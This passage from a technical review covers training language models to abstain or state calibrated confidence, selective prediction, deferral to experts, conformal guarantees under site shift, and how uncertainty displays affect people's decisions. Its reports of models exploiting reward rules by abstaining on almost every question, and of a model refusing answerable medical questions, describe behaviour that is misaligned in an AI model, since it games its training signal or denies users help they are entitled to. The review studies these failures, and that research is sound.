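A fixed penalty can also make a model stop answering. *KARL* (2026) found that models trained with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer often learned to abstain on every question. Most attempts are wrong early in training, so abstaining scores better than trying. Once the model abstains in all its responses to a question, they all get the same score, so nothing pushes it back towards answering. Rewarding only right answers eliminated abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*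 (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining could greatly reduce wrong answers without badly lowering accuracy, particularly in larger models.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model trained to follow whatever confidence target the user writes in the prompt. Another team's earlier attempt failed because the model gave about as many wrong answers at every target. The paper attributes this failure to a standard training step that takes each response's score, subtracts the average for its group of responses, and divides by the group's standard deviation.

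Suppose a group contains four wrong answers and four abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong answers normalise to −1 and the abstentions to +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, which again gives −1 and +1. The training signal is therefore the same whether the user asked for 50% or 90% certainty.

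He and colleagues removed the division, but large penalties could then dominate training, since t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. To prevent this, they multiplied all the rewards for a given target by (1 − t)^b and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. The multiplier is the same for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when q is above t.

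They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 30,000 mathematics and reading questions. When they raised the target from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. For every 100 questions, that is roughly 16 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer right ones.

Unlike the earlier model, this one responded to the target, but a user who asked for 90% accuracy got 81%. These figures are averages over eight tests. Some tests resembled the training questions and others, such as graduate-level science, did not, so the averages do not show how well the behaviour carried over to new subjects.

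### A reward for honest confidence

A model can also be trained to answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Training can then use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score when the stated probability is the true one. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

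Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built this into a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If s is the stated confidence and c is the outcome, the reward is

$$R = c - (s-c)^2$$

If the answer is right with probability q, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = q - \bigl[q(1-s)^2 + (1-q)s^2\bigr] = q^2 - (s-q)^2$$

The last term is zero when s equals q and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if the model reports 60% confidence, 0.27 if it reports 90% and 0.20 if it reports 100%. The q² term also rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right.

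Without the first part of the reward, c, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Even with c, the absurd answer would score higher than an honest 50% answer if the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, because the honest answer would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 and the absurd one would score 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a version that weights accuracy by α and calibration by 1 − α. Honest confidence still scores best for any α below 1, but the formula implies that α should be at least one half. Below that, the model can raise its score by replacing an answer that is very unlikely to be right with one that is certain to be wrong.

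Training can teach a model to abstain from almost every question if the reward scores only confidence, because a non-answer with 0% confidence then gets a perfect score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained a small Qwen 3 model on mathematics problems with several rewards. The model abstained on 3.1% of questions before training. After training, it abstained on 99.9% with a logarithmic reward and 98.8% with a Brier reward, but only 0.6% with a third reward.

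### Does the gain hold on new subjects?

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would sometimes lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The table compares this model with the original model, with a model rewarded only for right answers, and with a second network trained to judge that model's answers.

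| Training | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | Accuracy, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 53.3% |
| Right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 53.9% |
| Right answers only, with second network | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 53.9% |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 56.2% |

On the other sets, RLCR still had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as on HotpotQA. But its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21, so a developer who tested it only on questions like those in training would have greatly overestimated how accurate its confidence was elsewhere. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on new subjects is often high. The model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

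The subject used for training also matters. After RLCR training on mathematics, AUROC was 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on other subjects, and ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.25.

RLCR models write a short analysis of their uncertainty before giving their confidence as a number. Leaving out the analysis raised ECE on the other datasets from 0.21 to 0.26 but shortened responses by about 40%. Asking the model trained only for right answers to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39, so prompting for reflection is a weak substitute for training.

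Later work is less favourable to RLCR. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a new method, CARE, with RLCR and three other methods that also score one answer's confidence at a time. RLCR had a better ECE than CARE only on questions like those in training. On one set of mathematics problems, RLCR and the three similar methods mostly reported high confidence and were overconfident overall, and RLCR almost never reported very low confidence.

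Damani and colleagues, like He and colleagues, trained and tested their models in English. Their results don't show whether a model that learns to report its confidence accurately in English would also do so in Swahili or Hindi, where confidence is often already less reliable.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Supervised methods are simpler. In R-Tuning, developers ask a model questions with known answers, then fine-tune it on examples that express certainty about the questions it answered correctly and doubt about the ones it got wrong. They hope the model will learn what its mistakes have in common and express doubt about similar questions.

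The labels count lucky guesses as knowledge. They also describe the model before fine-tuning, which can change what it gets right. Reinforcement learning instead scores new answers as the model changes, and Damani and colleagues suggest this may be one reason why RLCR generalised better than a separately trained judge.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares training a model to abstain with training a separate selector to decide which of the model's answers to show. The researchers used Qwen3-14B and short factual questions in English. To train the selector, they had the model write four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. They labelled all 8,000 answers right or wrong and trained the selector, an add-on to the same model, to predict the label from the question and answer.

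The baseline was to ask the original model whether its answer was true and calibrate the resulting probability. With confidence targets of 0.65 and 0.85, the average results on new TriviaQA questions were:

| Method | Coverage | Error rate among answers shown | Right answers per 1,000 questions | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 156 | 46 |
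| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 264 | 45 |

The selector showed over 100 more right answers per 1,000 questions and almost the same number of wrong ones. Recalibration alone could not have done this, so the selector must have learned something new about which answers were likely to be wrong.

Terven and colleagues calibrated the selector on TriviaQA and then applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. The gain did not fully carry over. The selector still beat the baseline, but its average score was below zero at the same two targets, so a system that abstained on every question would have scored better.

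Training the model itself to abstain produced no consistent gain in 12 runs. Each run used only 504 questions, compared with 30,000 in the study by He and colleagues, so this is weak evidence against reinforcement learning. Still, the results suggest that a team with one computer and a few thousand labelled questions may do better by training a selector instead.

*You Only Pass Once* (2026) suggests why a trained abstention system can do worse on a new dataset. It tested a small network with an added "cannot answer" output, trained on one set of questions and used on another. Performance fell because the answers got worse and the cut-off no longer suited the new questions, but the score used to decide when to abstain still worked. Similarly, RLCR's ranking held up better than its confidence values on HotpotQA. In such cases, a developer could keep the trained score and choose a new cut-off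 for the new setting. *You Only Pass Once* does this without labels by abstaining on the quarter of the new questions with the lowest scores, although a quarter may be too many or too few.

### When training makes abstention worse

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers usually train them by rewarding right answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets of questions that models should abstain from answering. The questions had unknown answers, missing details, false premises, outdated information or answers that depend on opinion. Training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

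These questions differ from those in TriviaQA, which all have an answer that the model may or may not know. If a farmer asks how much to spray without naming the crop, the question can't be answered, however much the model knows. When a model is trained only on solvable problems and rewarded only for solving them, nothing in that training encourages it to point out missing information.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal activity reflects whether a problem is solvable, even when they go on to answer an unsolvable one. This may make the failure easier to fix, since training would only have to teach the model to use that information in its reply.

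*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It found that ten steps of training on a single mathematics problem with a missing premise were enough to change when a reasoning model abstained. It compared this with training on a pool of 1,125 problems, 679 of them unanswerable, and tested three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics and on three kinds of question outside mathematics. Since one example can change when a model abstains, the change may also be easy to undo.

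*Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to refuse unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. Refusals and explanations improved in most of the eight areas tested, including some outside the training data. The largest gains were in mathematics, which overlapped most with the training. In some safety-sensitive areas, the model also answered slightly fewer answerable questions correctly because it refused too often. For example, someone with an ordinary question about a medicine might get a refusal even though the model could have answered correctly.

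### An explicit option to abstain

The format of a question can discourage a model from abstaining, even without further training. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested open and commercial language models on multiple-choice medical questions. They changed the questions in ways meant to confuse the models, and separately added an explicit option to abstain. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of plausible answers.

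Even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Giving them an explicit option to abstain consistently made abstention safer and had a far larger effect than altering the questions. Bigger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. A medical exam question with only four answers gives a model no natural way to express doubt, much as an image classifier without a "none of these" label must name a disease.

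Any clinic that uses a model to choose from a fixed list should include an "unsure" option, because adding one takes almost no effort. In an ordinary conversation, the model can already say that it is unsure, but these results do not show how often it would.

### How often do current models guess?

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience with 6,000 questions on 42 topics to measure both knowledge and guessing. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* takes all the responses that are not fully correct, which are wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions, and defines the hallucination rate as the share that are wrong answers. A rate of 59% therefore means that 59% of these responses are wrong answers, not that 59% of all the model's answers are wrong.

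OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and its smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), also from Artificial Analysis, reports much lower rates for Google's models, with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It reports 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

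Argon's caution comes with less knowledge. It answered 48% of all the questions correctly, compared with 58% for Carbon and about 65% for Opus 5.5. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose shows when the caution is worth having. This table estimates results per 100 questions from the published figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
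| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 53 | 43 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 46 | 42 | 30 |

Opus 5.5 is best when mistakes carry no penalty, Carbon when the penalty equals the gain from a right answer, and Argon, by a clear margin, when the penalty is nine times that gain. The models were not told about the larger penalties and might abstain more if told about them, so the last two columns show only how they behaved on this test, not the limit of what they can do.

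How often a model guesses when it does not know the answer can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without any loss of accuracy. On the revised test, it rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A service that upgrades to a model that is better overall could therefore get confident wrong answers more often when the model does not know.

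The figures also depend heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then changed it to 2%. Artificial Analysis uses difficult questions and leaves out a model's right answers when it calculates the rate, so its figures are not comparable with OpenAI's. A low rate on factual questions does not show that a model would notice a missing detail in a patient's message.

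Kalai and colleagues want the main leaderboards to stop rewarding guesses, and some have begun to change. The latest version of the overall Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 5% of its weight to avoiding hallucination on the AA-Omniscience benchmark. Accuracy on the same questions counts for 10%, so a lucky guess still earns credit.

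## When should a model hold back, and can its error rate be guaranteed at a new site?

Someone has to choose the confidence cut-off below which a model abstains. Chow's rule, from around 1970, sets it by weighing the harm of a mistake against the burden of a referral, but it relies on accurate confidence scores. Conformal prediction can limit errors even when those scores are inaccurate, but it needs labelled cases that resemble the new ones, which a clinic or farm service in a new place may not have.

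### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs C_e, a referral costs C_r and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p)C_e on average. Abstaining is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_e > C_r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 1-p > \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If a wrong treatment counts as a loss of 50 and a referral as a loss of 5, the model should abstain and refer the case when its chance of a mistake is above 5/50, or 10%. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for language models gives the same cut-off when the confidence target is 0.9.

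The costs can differ between cases, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a referral cost that depends on the input. A referral might cost 20 for a patient who lives a day's journey from the nearest specialist, which would raise the limit to 40%. If a referral cost 25 or more, a model choosing between two answers should never abstain, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

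The rule can go badly wrong when the model's confidence is inaccurate. Suppose a model reports 92% confidence in each of 100 answers at a new site, but only 70 are right. At 92% confidence, the expected cost of an answer is 0.08 × 50 = 4, which is less than the 5 it costs to refer a case, so the model answers. The actual average cost is 0.30 × 50 = 15, so the clinic loses 1,500 on these cases, when referring them all would have cost 500. Too little confidence does less harm in this example. If the model reported 85% confidence but was right 97% of the time, it would refer all 100 cases at a cost of 500, when answering them would have cost 150.

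Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, therefore advise against applying Chow's rule to estimated probabilities and prefer to choose the cut-off from the model's mistakes on labelled cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate cut-off for each class, which helps if, for example, a model is overconfident about rust but not about blight. Either way, the labelled cases must come from conditions like those at the new site, or the cut-off will be wrong there too.

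Chow's rule also covers only the answers on the model's list, so it cannot detect a disease missing from that list. Hendrickx and colleagues call abstaining on such inputs novelty rejection, unlike ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot distinguish between known answers.

### How many cases can staff take?

A service that receives 10,000 queries a day and defers 20% of them needs people to answer 2,000. At five minutes each, that is about 167 hours of work, or 21 people working eight-hour days. Five people could answer only 480. The model would then have to answer the other 1,520, even though Chow's rule would defer them. After a distribution shift, more queries may fall below the cut-off while the number of staff stays the same.

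Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best cut-off when deferred queries wait in a queue. If b queries are waiting, the system should defer when the model's accuracy at its current confidence level is below

$$1-\frac{M(b)}{C_e}$$

Here M(b) is the cost of one review plus the cost of the extra waiting it causes. With C_e = 50, the cut-off is 90% when M is 5. If a longer queue raises M to 15, the cut-off falls to 70%. When the queue is full, the system cannot defer, so the model answers even the queries it will probably get wrong. A real service could at least tell those users that nobody has checked the answer.

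The system of Saketos and colleagues learns how accurate the model is at each confidence level while in use, so a new site would not need a separate calibration set. But it learns the right answer only for queries that an expert has reviewed. If the model happens to be right in the first few reviews at a confidence level, the system may start accepting answers at that level without review, and later errors would go undetected. To avoid this, it uses a low estimate of accuracy, starting at zero, and defers to the expert until the reviews provide enough evidence. The method assumes that experts are always right and that accuracy at each level never changes. If conditions changed later, the answers accepted without review would provide no new labels for detecting the problem.

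Another way to save staff time is to ask an expert about only one part of a case. In *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024), a model estimates whether an image shows certain features, then uses those estimates to make a diagnosis. In one example, it gives a skin lesion a 62% chance of being melanoma, below the 90% cut-off for giving an answer. After an expert confirms a dotted pattern and irregular blood vessels, the model can answer.

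To decide which feature to check, Joren and colleagues calculate how much the answer could change the diagnosis. If a feature is present with probability q, and the probability of melanoma is f₁ with the feature and f₀ without it, then

$$\text{gain} = q(1-q)\,(f_1-f_0)^2$$

Suppose the presence of a feature would raise the probability of melanoma from 30% to 90%. If the model is unsure whether the feature is present (q = 0.5), the gain from having an expert check is 0.09. If the model is already 95% sure, the gain is only 0.017, and the expert's time is better spent elsewhere. The accuracy of the final answers still depends on calibrated probabilities.

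### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to a referral, but the person who receives the case can also be wrong. In learning to defer, the system learns from past cases where the model and the expert are each likely to make mistakes. If the model is right with probability m and the expert with probability e, deferring is cheaper when

$$5 + 50(1-e) < 50(1-m) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad e-m > 0.10$$

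With an expert who is always right, this becomes Chow's rule. Otherwise, the two can disagree:

| Case | Model right | Expert right | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear symptoms | 95% | 98% | Answer | Answer |
| Blurred photograph | 60% | 62% | Refer | Answer |
| Disease the expert knows well | 60% | 95% | Refer | Refer |

For the blurred photograph, neither the model nor the expert is reliable, so the real remedy is a new photograph.

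According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most work on deferral involves one model and one person, with the deferral rule learned in advance from labelled cases and the person's past decisions. This is a problem at a new site, where the cases and the experts are different. An expert's reliability can also change during a shift. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) let the deferral rule use the expert's recent results, so it can send fewer cases to someone who is getting tired. Their method outperformed earlier ones in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection. However, the system must find out soon after each decision whether the expert was right, which is difficult if the outcome takes months to appear.

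### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested abstention on five collections of images and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Average accuracy improved in all five as the models abstained more, but the groups with the lowest accuracy gained less or lost accuracy. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20. In a task of identifying hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy for the worst group fell.

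One of the tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these may be the patients nobody has diagnosed or treated. When models abstained more often, accuracy for this group sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with a quantity called the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins near zero. What remains is a mixture of confident right answers and confident mistakes, and the balance depends on where the group's margins are centred. The table gives an example with two groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, where the model abstains if its confidence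 is below 1:

| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Share of cases answered | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

In the second group, the model's most confident answers are its least accurate, so a stricter cut-off lowers the accuracy of the remaining answers. The average accuracy over both groups could still improve if the first group is larger.

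Training that minimises the loss on the worst group, rather than the average loss, made accuracy more equal across groups before the model abstained. Abstaining then helped every group, although small differences remained. Developers must know the groups in advance to train this way, so it may not help a group that appears only at the new site.

### Conformal prediction with 99 cases

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. In this context, "coverage" means the share of cases whose set contains the truth, not the share of cases that the model answers. For 90% coverage, or an error limit α of 10%, a developer can proceed as follows:

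1. Run the model on 99 labelled cases that it did not train on.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the 90th smallest score becomes the threshold.
4. For each new case, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

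If the 90th score is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. A leaf with probabilities of 97% for blight, 2% for rust and 1% for healthy gets the set {blight}. A leaf with 70%, 20% and 10% gets {blight, rust}. A simple policy would be to act when the set has exactly one answer and refer all other cases to a person.

If the new case comes from the same conditions as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 scores. It then has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. The guarantee does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A poor model gets a higher threshold and therefore larger sets, which are less useful but contain the right answer just as often.

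The 90% coverage guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases must be equally likely. A new scanner, a different mix of diseases or a new set of patients can break this assumption. The system's stated coverage would still be 90%, and without labels from the new site nobody could tell that it was wrong.

### What 90% coverage leaves out

Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over patients and possible calibration sets, so it does not mean that each patient's prediction set has a 90% chance of containing the truth.

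The coverage guarantee also does not apply to the single answers that a clinic would act on. Suppose a model gives 500 of 1,000 patients a set of every possible answer, which always includes the correct one. It gives each of the other 500 a single answer, and 100 of these are wrong. Coverage across all patients is 90%, but the error rate among the single answers is 20%.

Most of the errors can fall on patients with a rare outcome. If a share π of patients have the outcome, 90% coverage overall guarantees only that coverage among them is at least 1 − 0.10/π. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, studied 123 lung cancer patients, of whom 28 (22.8%) died within two years. At that share, 90% coverage overall guarantees only 56% coverage among the patients who died.

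They took a model trained on another group of patients, where deaths were more common, and examined what would happen if a hospital released without review everyone whose set contained only "survives". At first the model released nobody. They then corrected for the lower death rate by adding a constant to the log-odds, which is a standard repair for prevalence shift. They chose thresholds on separate patients and repeated the analysis with 200 random divisions of the data:

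| Method | Overall coverage | Patients sent to staff | Deaths among patients released, as a share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no correction | 91.7% | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, with correction | 91.0% | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate threshold for each outcome | – | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The correction more than halved the workload and barely changed overall coverage, partly by releasing patients who later died instead of sending them to staff. Separate thresholds for each outcome mostly prevented this, but they sent almost everyone to staff. At a 10% limit, the method needs at least nine deaths to set a useful threshold for that outcome, and the calibration set of 31 patients contained about seven on average. With or without the correction, a second model based on features of the scans released about 41% of the patients who died, so the correction is not always the cause.

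### Reweighting for a new site

If only the inputs have changed, a developer can reweight the calibration cases to resemble those at the new site. Each case gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Suppose 20 of 100 calibration patients are over 60, compared with 80% of patients at the new clinic. Each older patient gets a weight of 80/20 = 4 and each younger one gets 20/80 = 0.25. The threshold is the score below which 90% of the total weight lies. That total includes the new patient's weight, and because the new patient's score is unknown, the method treats the score as infinitely high. For an older patient, this weight is 4 out of 104, or about 4%, which is less than the 10% allowed above the threshold, so the method can still find one.

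If only one of the 100 calibration patients is over 60, that person gets a weight of 80, and so does each new older patient. A new older patient then accounts for 80 of the total weight of 180, or 44%. Since this is more than 10%, no finite threshold works, and the method has to return every possible answer for every older patient. If the calibration set has no older patients, there are none to reweight.

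*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the safety margin needed for a related guarantee grows in proportion to the largest weight. Capping the weights makes the results more stable but generally biases the estimated error rate.

Reweighting also fails if the right answer for a given input has changed. With the naturally mottled leaves described earlier, no number of unlabelled photographs could show whether the mottling meant "virus" or "healthy". Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, for guarantees that must hold separately for each class. Two sites can have identical inputs but need different thresholds, so a method that works at both without local labels must return unnecessarily large sets at one of them.

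The proof allows for any kind of shift, so it does not rule out label-free methods when there is good reason to believe that only the inputs or only the disease rates have changed. Otherwise, the clinic needs labelled local cases.

### Eye photographs and CT scans

Conformal risk control extends the idea from sets of answers to other kinds of error. For example, a model that traces blood vessels in an eye photograph gives each pixel a probability and marks those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off means missing fewer vessel pixels but marking more of the background by mistake. If R̂ is the average share of vessel pixels missed in n labelled images, the method chooses the highest cut-off for which

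$$\frac{n\hat{R}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The added 1 covers the case where the model misses every vessel in the next image. Again assuming exchangeability, the model is guaranteed to miss at most a share α of vessel pixels on average.

*Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (August 2026) tested whether an error limit set at one site holds at another, using three public collections of eye photographs taken with different cameras in different populations. A model limited to missing 15% of vessel pixels at one site missed 27% at a harder one. Temperature scaling and similar corrections could not help because they preserve the order in which the model ranks the pixels, so the method chooses a new cut-off that marks the same ones.

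Reweighting also failed because the sites hardly overlapped. A classifier could identify a photograph's site from its image features with an AUROC of 1.00, so the weights were effectively unlimited and no useful cut-off remained. Because the sites differed so clearly, a check that used only unlabelled images reliably flagged the unfamiliar ones. The study's system uses such a check to defer unfamiliar images and applies its error limit only to the images it accepts.

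Six labelled images from the new site were enough to restore a valid and useful limit. Six is also the smallest number that can satisfy the formula at 15%, since with five images the left side is at least 1/6, or 16.7%. With six, the model can miss at most 0.8% of vessel pixels in the labelled images, so it has to use a very cautious cut-off. Vessels may suit such a small sample because each photograph contains many of them. The limit holds on average over possible samples of six, so a clinic that happens to draw six unusually easy images could have a higher error rate.

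In a similar test on CT scans, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026, *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*) set a separate cut-off for each of 12 organs so that a model would miss at most 10% of each organ on average. On scans from another collection, the model exceeded that limit for seven of the 12 organs, and the share of the duodenum that it missed rose from 6% to 30%. Both adrenal glands stayed within the limit only because their cut-off was zero, which made the model mark the entire scan as adrenal gland. A guarantee against missed tissue therefore needs a second check on how much the model marks by mistake.

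With 25 labelled scans from the new collection, Adhikary and colleagues could restore useful error limits for six organs. They compared conformal risk control with a stricter method that guarantees, with 90% certainty, that the cut-off keeps the average error within the limit. Under conformal risk control, the average error stayed below 10%, but for the worst organ, 17.4% of scans exceeded that level. In a few scans, the model missed nearly all of a gallbladder or right kidney. Under the stricter method, at most 1% of scans exceeded 10% error for any of the six organs.

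### Missing measurements in intensive care

Hospitals also differ in which measurements they record. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (September 2026), You, Ou and colleagues studied this with models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. Their main data came from 106,488 records at 82 hospitals. They found the measurement whose availability varied most between hospitals, divided patients by whether it was recorded, and set a separate conformal threshold for each group. They calibrated the thresholds at some hospitals and tested them at others.

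You and colleagues measured how far coverage strayed from 90% in the worse of the two groups. The table gives the improvement over a single threshold, in percentage points:

| Model | All test patients together | Each hospital separately |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Small neural network | 1.2 | 0.04 |

Most of the benefit disappeared within individual hospitals, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel when patients from several hospitals are combined. If coverage is 84% at one hospital and 96% at another of the same size, the combined figure is 90%, even though patients at the first hospital get much less protection than promised. Both the small negative result for gradient-boosted trees and that model's improvement in the combined data could be due to chance.

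The results for patients who died were much worse. With gradient-boosted trees and separate thresholds, overall coverage was 89.5%, but the sets contained "dies" for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so a system that predicted survival for everyone would have had coverage of over 89%. When You and colleagues multiplied every patient's predicted odds of death by four and recalibrated, coverage of deaths rose to 59.3%. Dividing the odds by four lowered it to 2.4%. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%, so a hospital that monitored only that figure would not have noticed the changes in coverage of deaths.

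Setting thresholds by both predicted risk and outcome raised coverage of deaths to 90.8%. But the prediction sets then contained both "survives" and "dies" for 63.7% of patients, so a hospital that reviews every ambiguous case would have to review nearly two-thirds of its patients.

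## How should uncertainty be shown so that people act on it well?

A warning is useful only if it changes what someone does. A service can express the same doubt in several ways, and each gives the user something different to do next:

| Form | Example | What the user can do next | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Blight, 70%" | Weigh the figure against the cost of treatment | People follow a wrong answer because the figure is high |
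| Hedging phrase | "I think it's blight" | Check with another source | Readers discount the phrase or have nowhere to check |
| Coloured flag | A red box beside the diagnosis | Stop and review the case | Frequent flags annoy people, who start dismissing them |
| Short list | "Blight or rust" | Look for signs that rule one out | The list gets long on difficult cases |
| Request | "Photograph the underside of the leaf" | Supply what is missing | The user lacks the time or means |
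| Silence with referral | "The model defers to you" | Decide alone or see an expert | People treat silence as a sign that nothing is wrong |

### Percentages and past performance

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recruited 272 American adults online to judge whether people in a US census survey earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants judged ten practice cases, then 40 that counted towards a bonus. One group worked alone, and four groups saw predictions from a model that was right on 32 of the 40 cases.

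| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, after being told that the model is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction with the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction with the model's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups of participants did significantly better than people working alone, and they gained fewer than two extra right answers in 40. An overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can't help anyone decide which predictions to reject. To get a figure for similar people, Behzad and colleagues trained a second, simpler model to sort people into groups according to where the first model tended to be right or wrong. Participants then saw the first model's accuracy for the group each case belonged to.

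*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article by the same team, applies these results to physicians. It recommends the similar-case figure and calls it especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original data only weakly support this. The displayed figures were suitably low for half of the model's mistakes and misleadingly high for the other half. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw the similar-case figure had 45% lower odds of following a mistake when the figure was low, but 88% higher odds when it was high. Ordinary confidence scores lowered the odds by 39% when they were low and nearly tripled them when they were high. The similar-case figure therefore still made confident mistakes more persuasive. It may mislead people a little less than confidence scores do, but the difference between the two displays was not statistically significant.

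This is especially concerning at a new site, where the model may make a larger share of its mistakes with high confidence. Either display could then do more harm than good, and the similar-case figure would describe cases from the old site. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which rarely happens in a clinic.

Even medical experts can accept a model's wrong predictions when they are shown its uncertainty. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a small test in which five medical experts saw images of blood cells, along with a model's prediction and uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, which encouraged the experts to agree.

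### Hedging phrases

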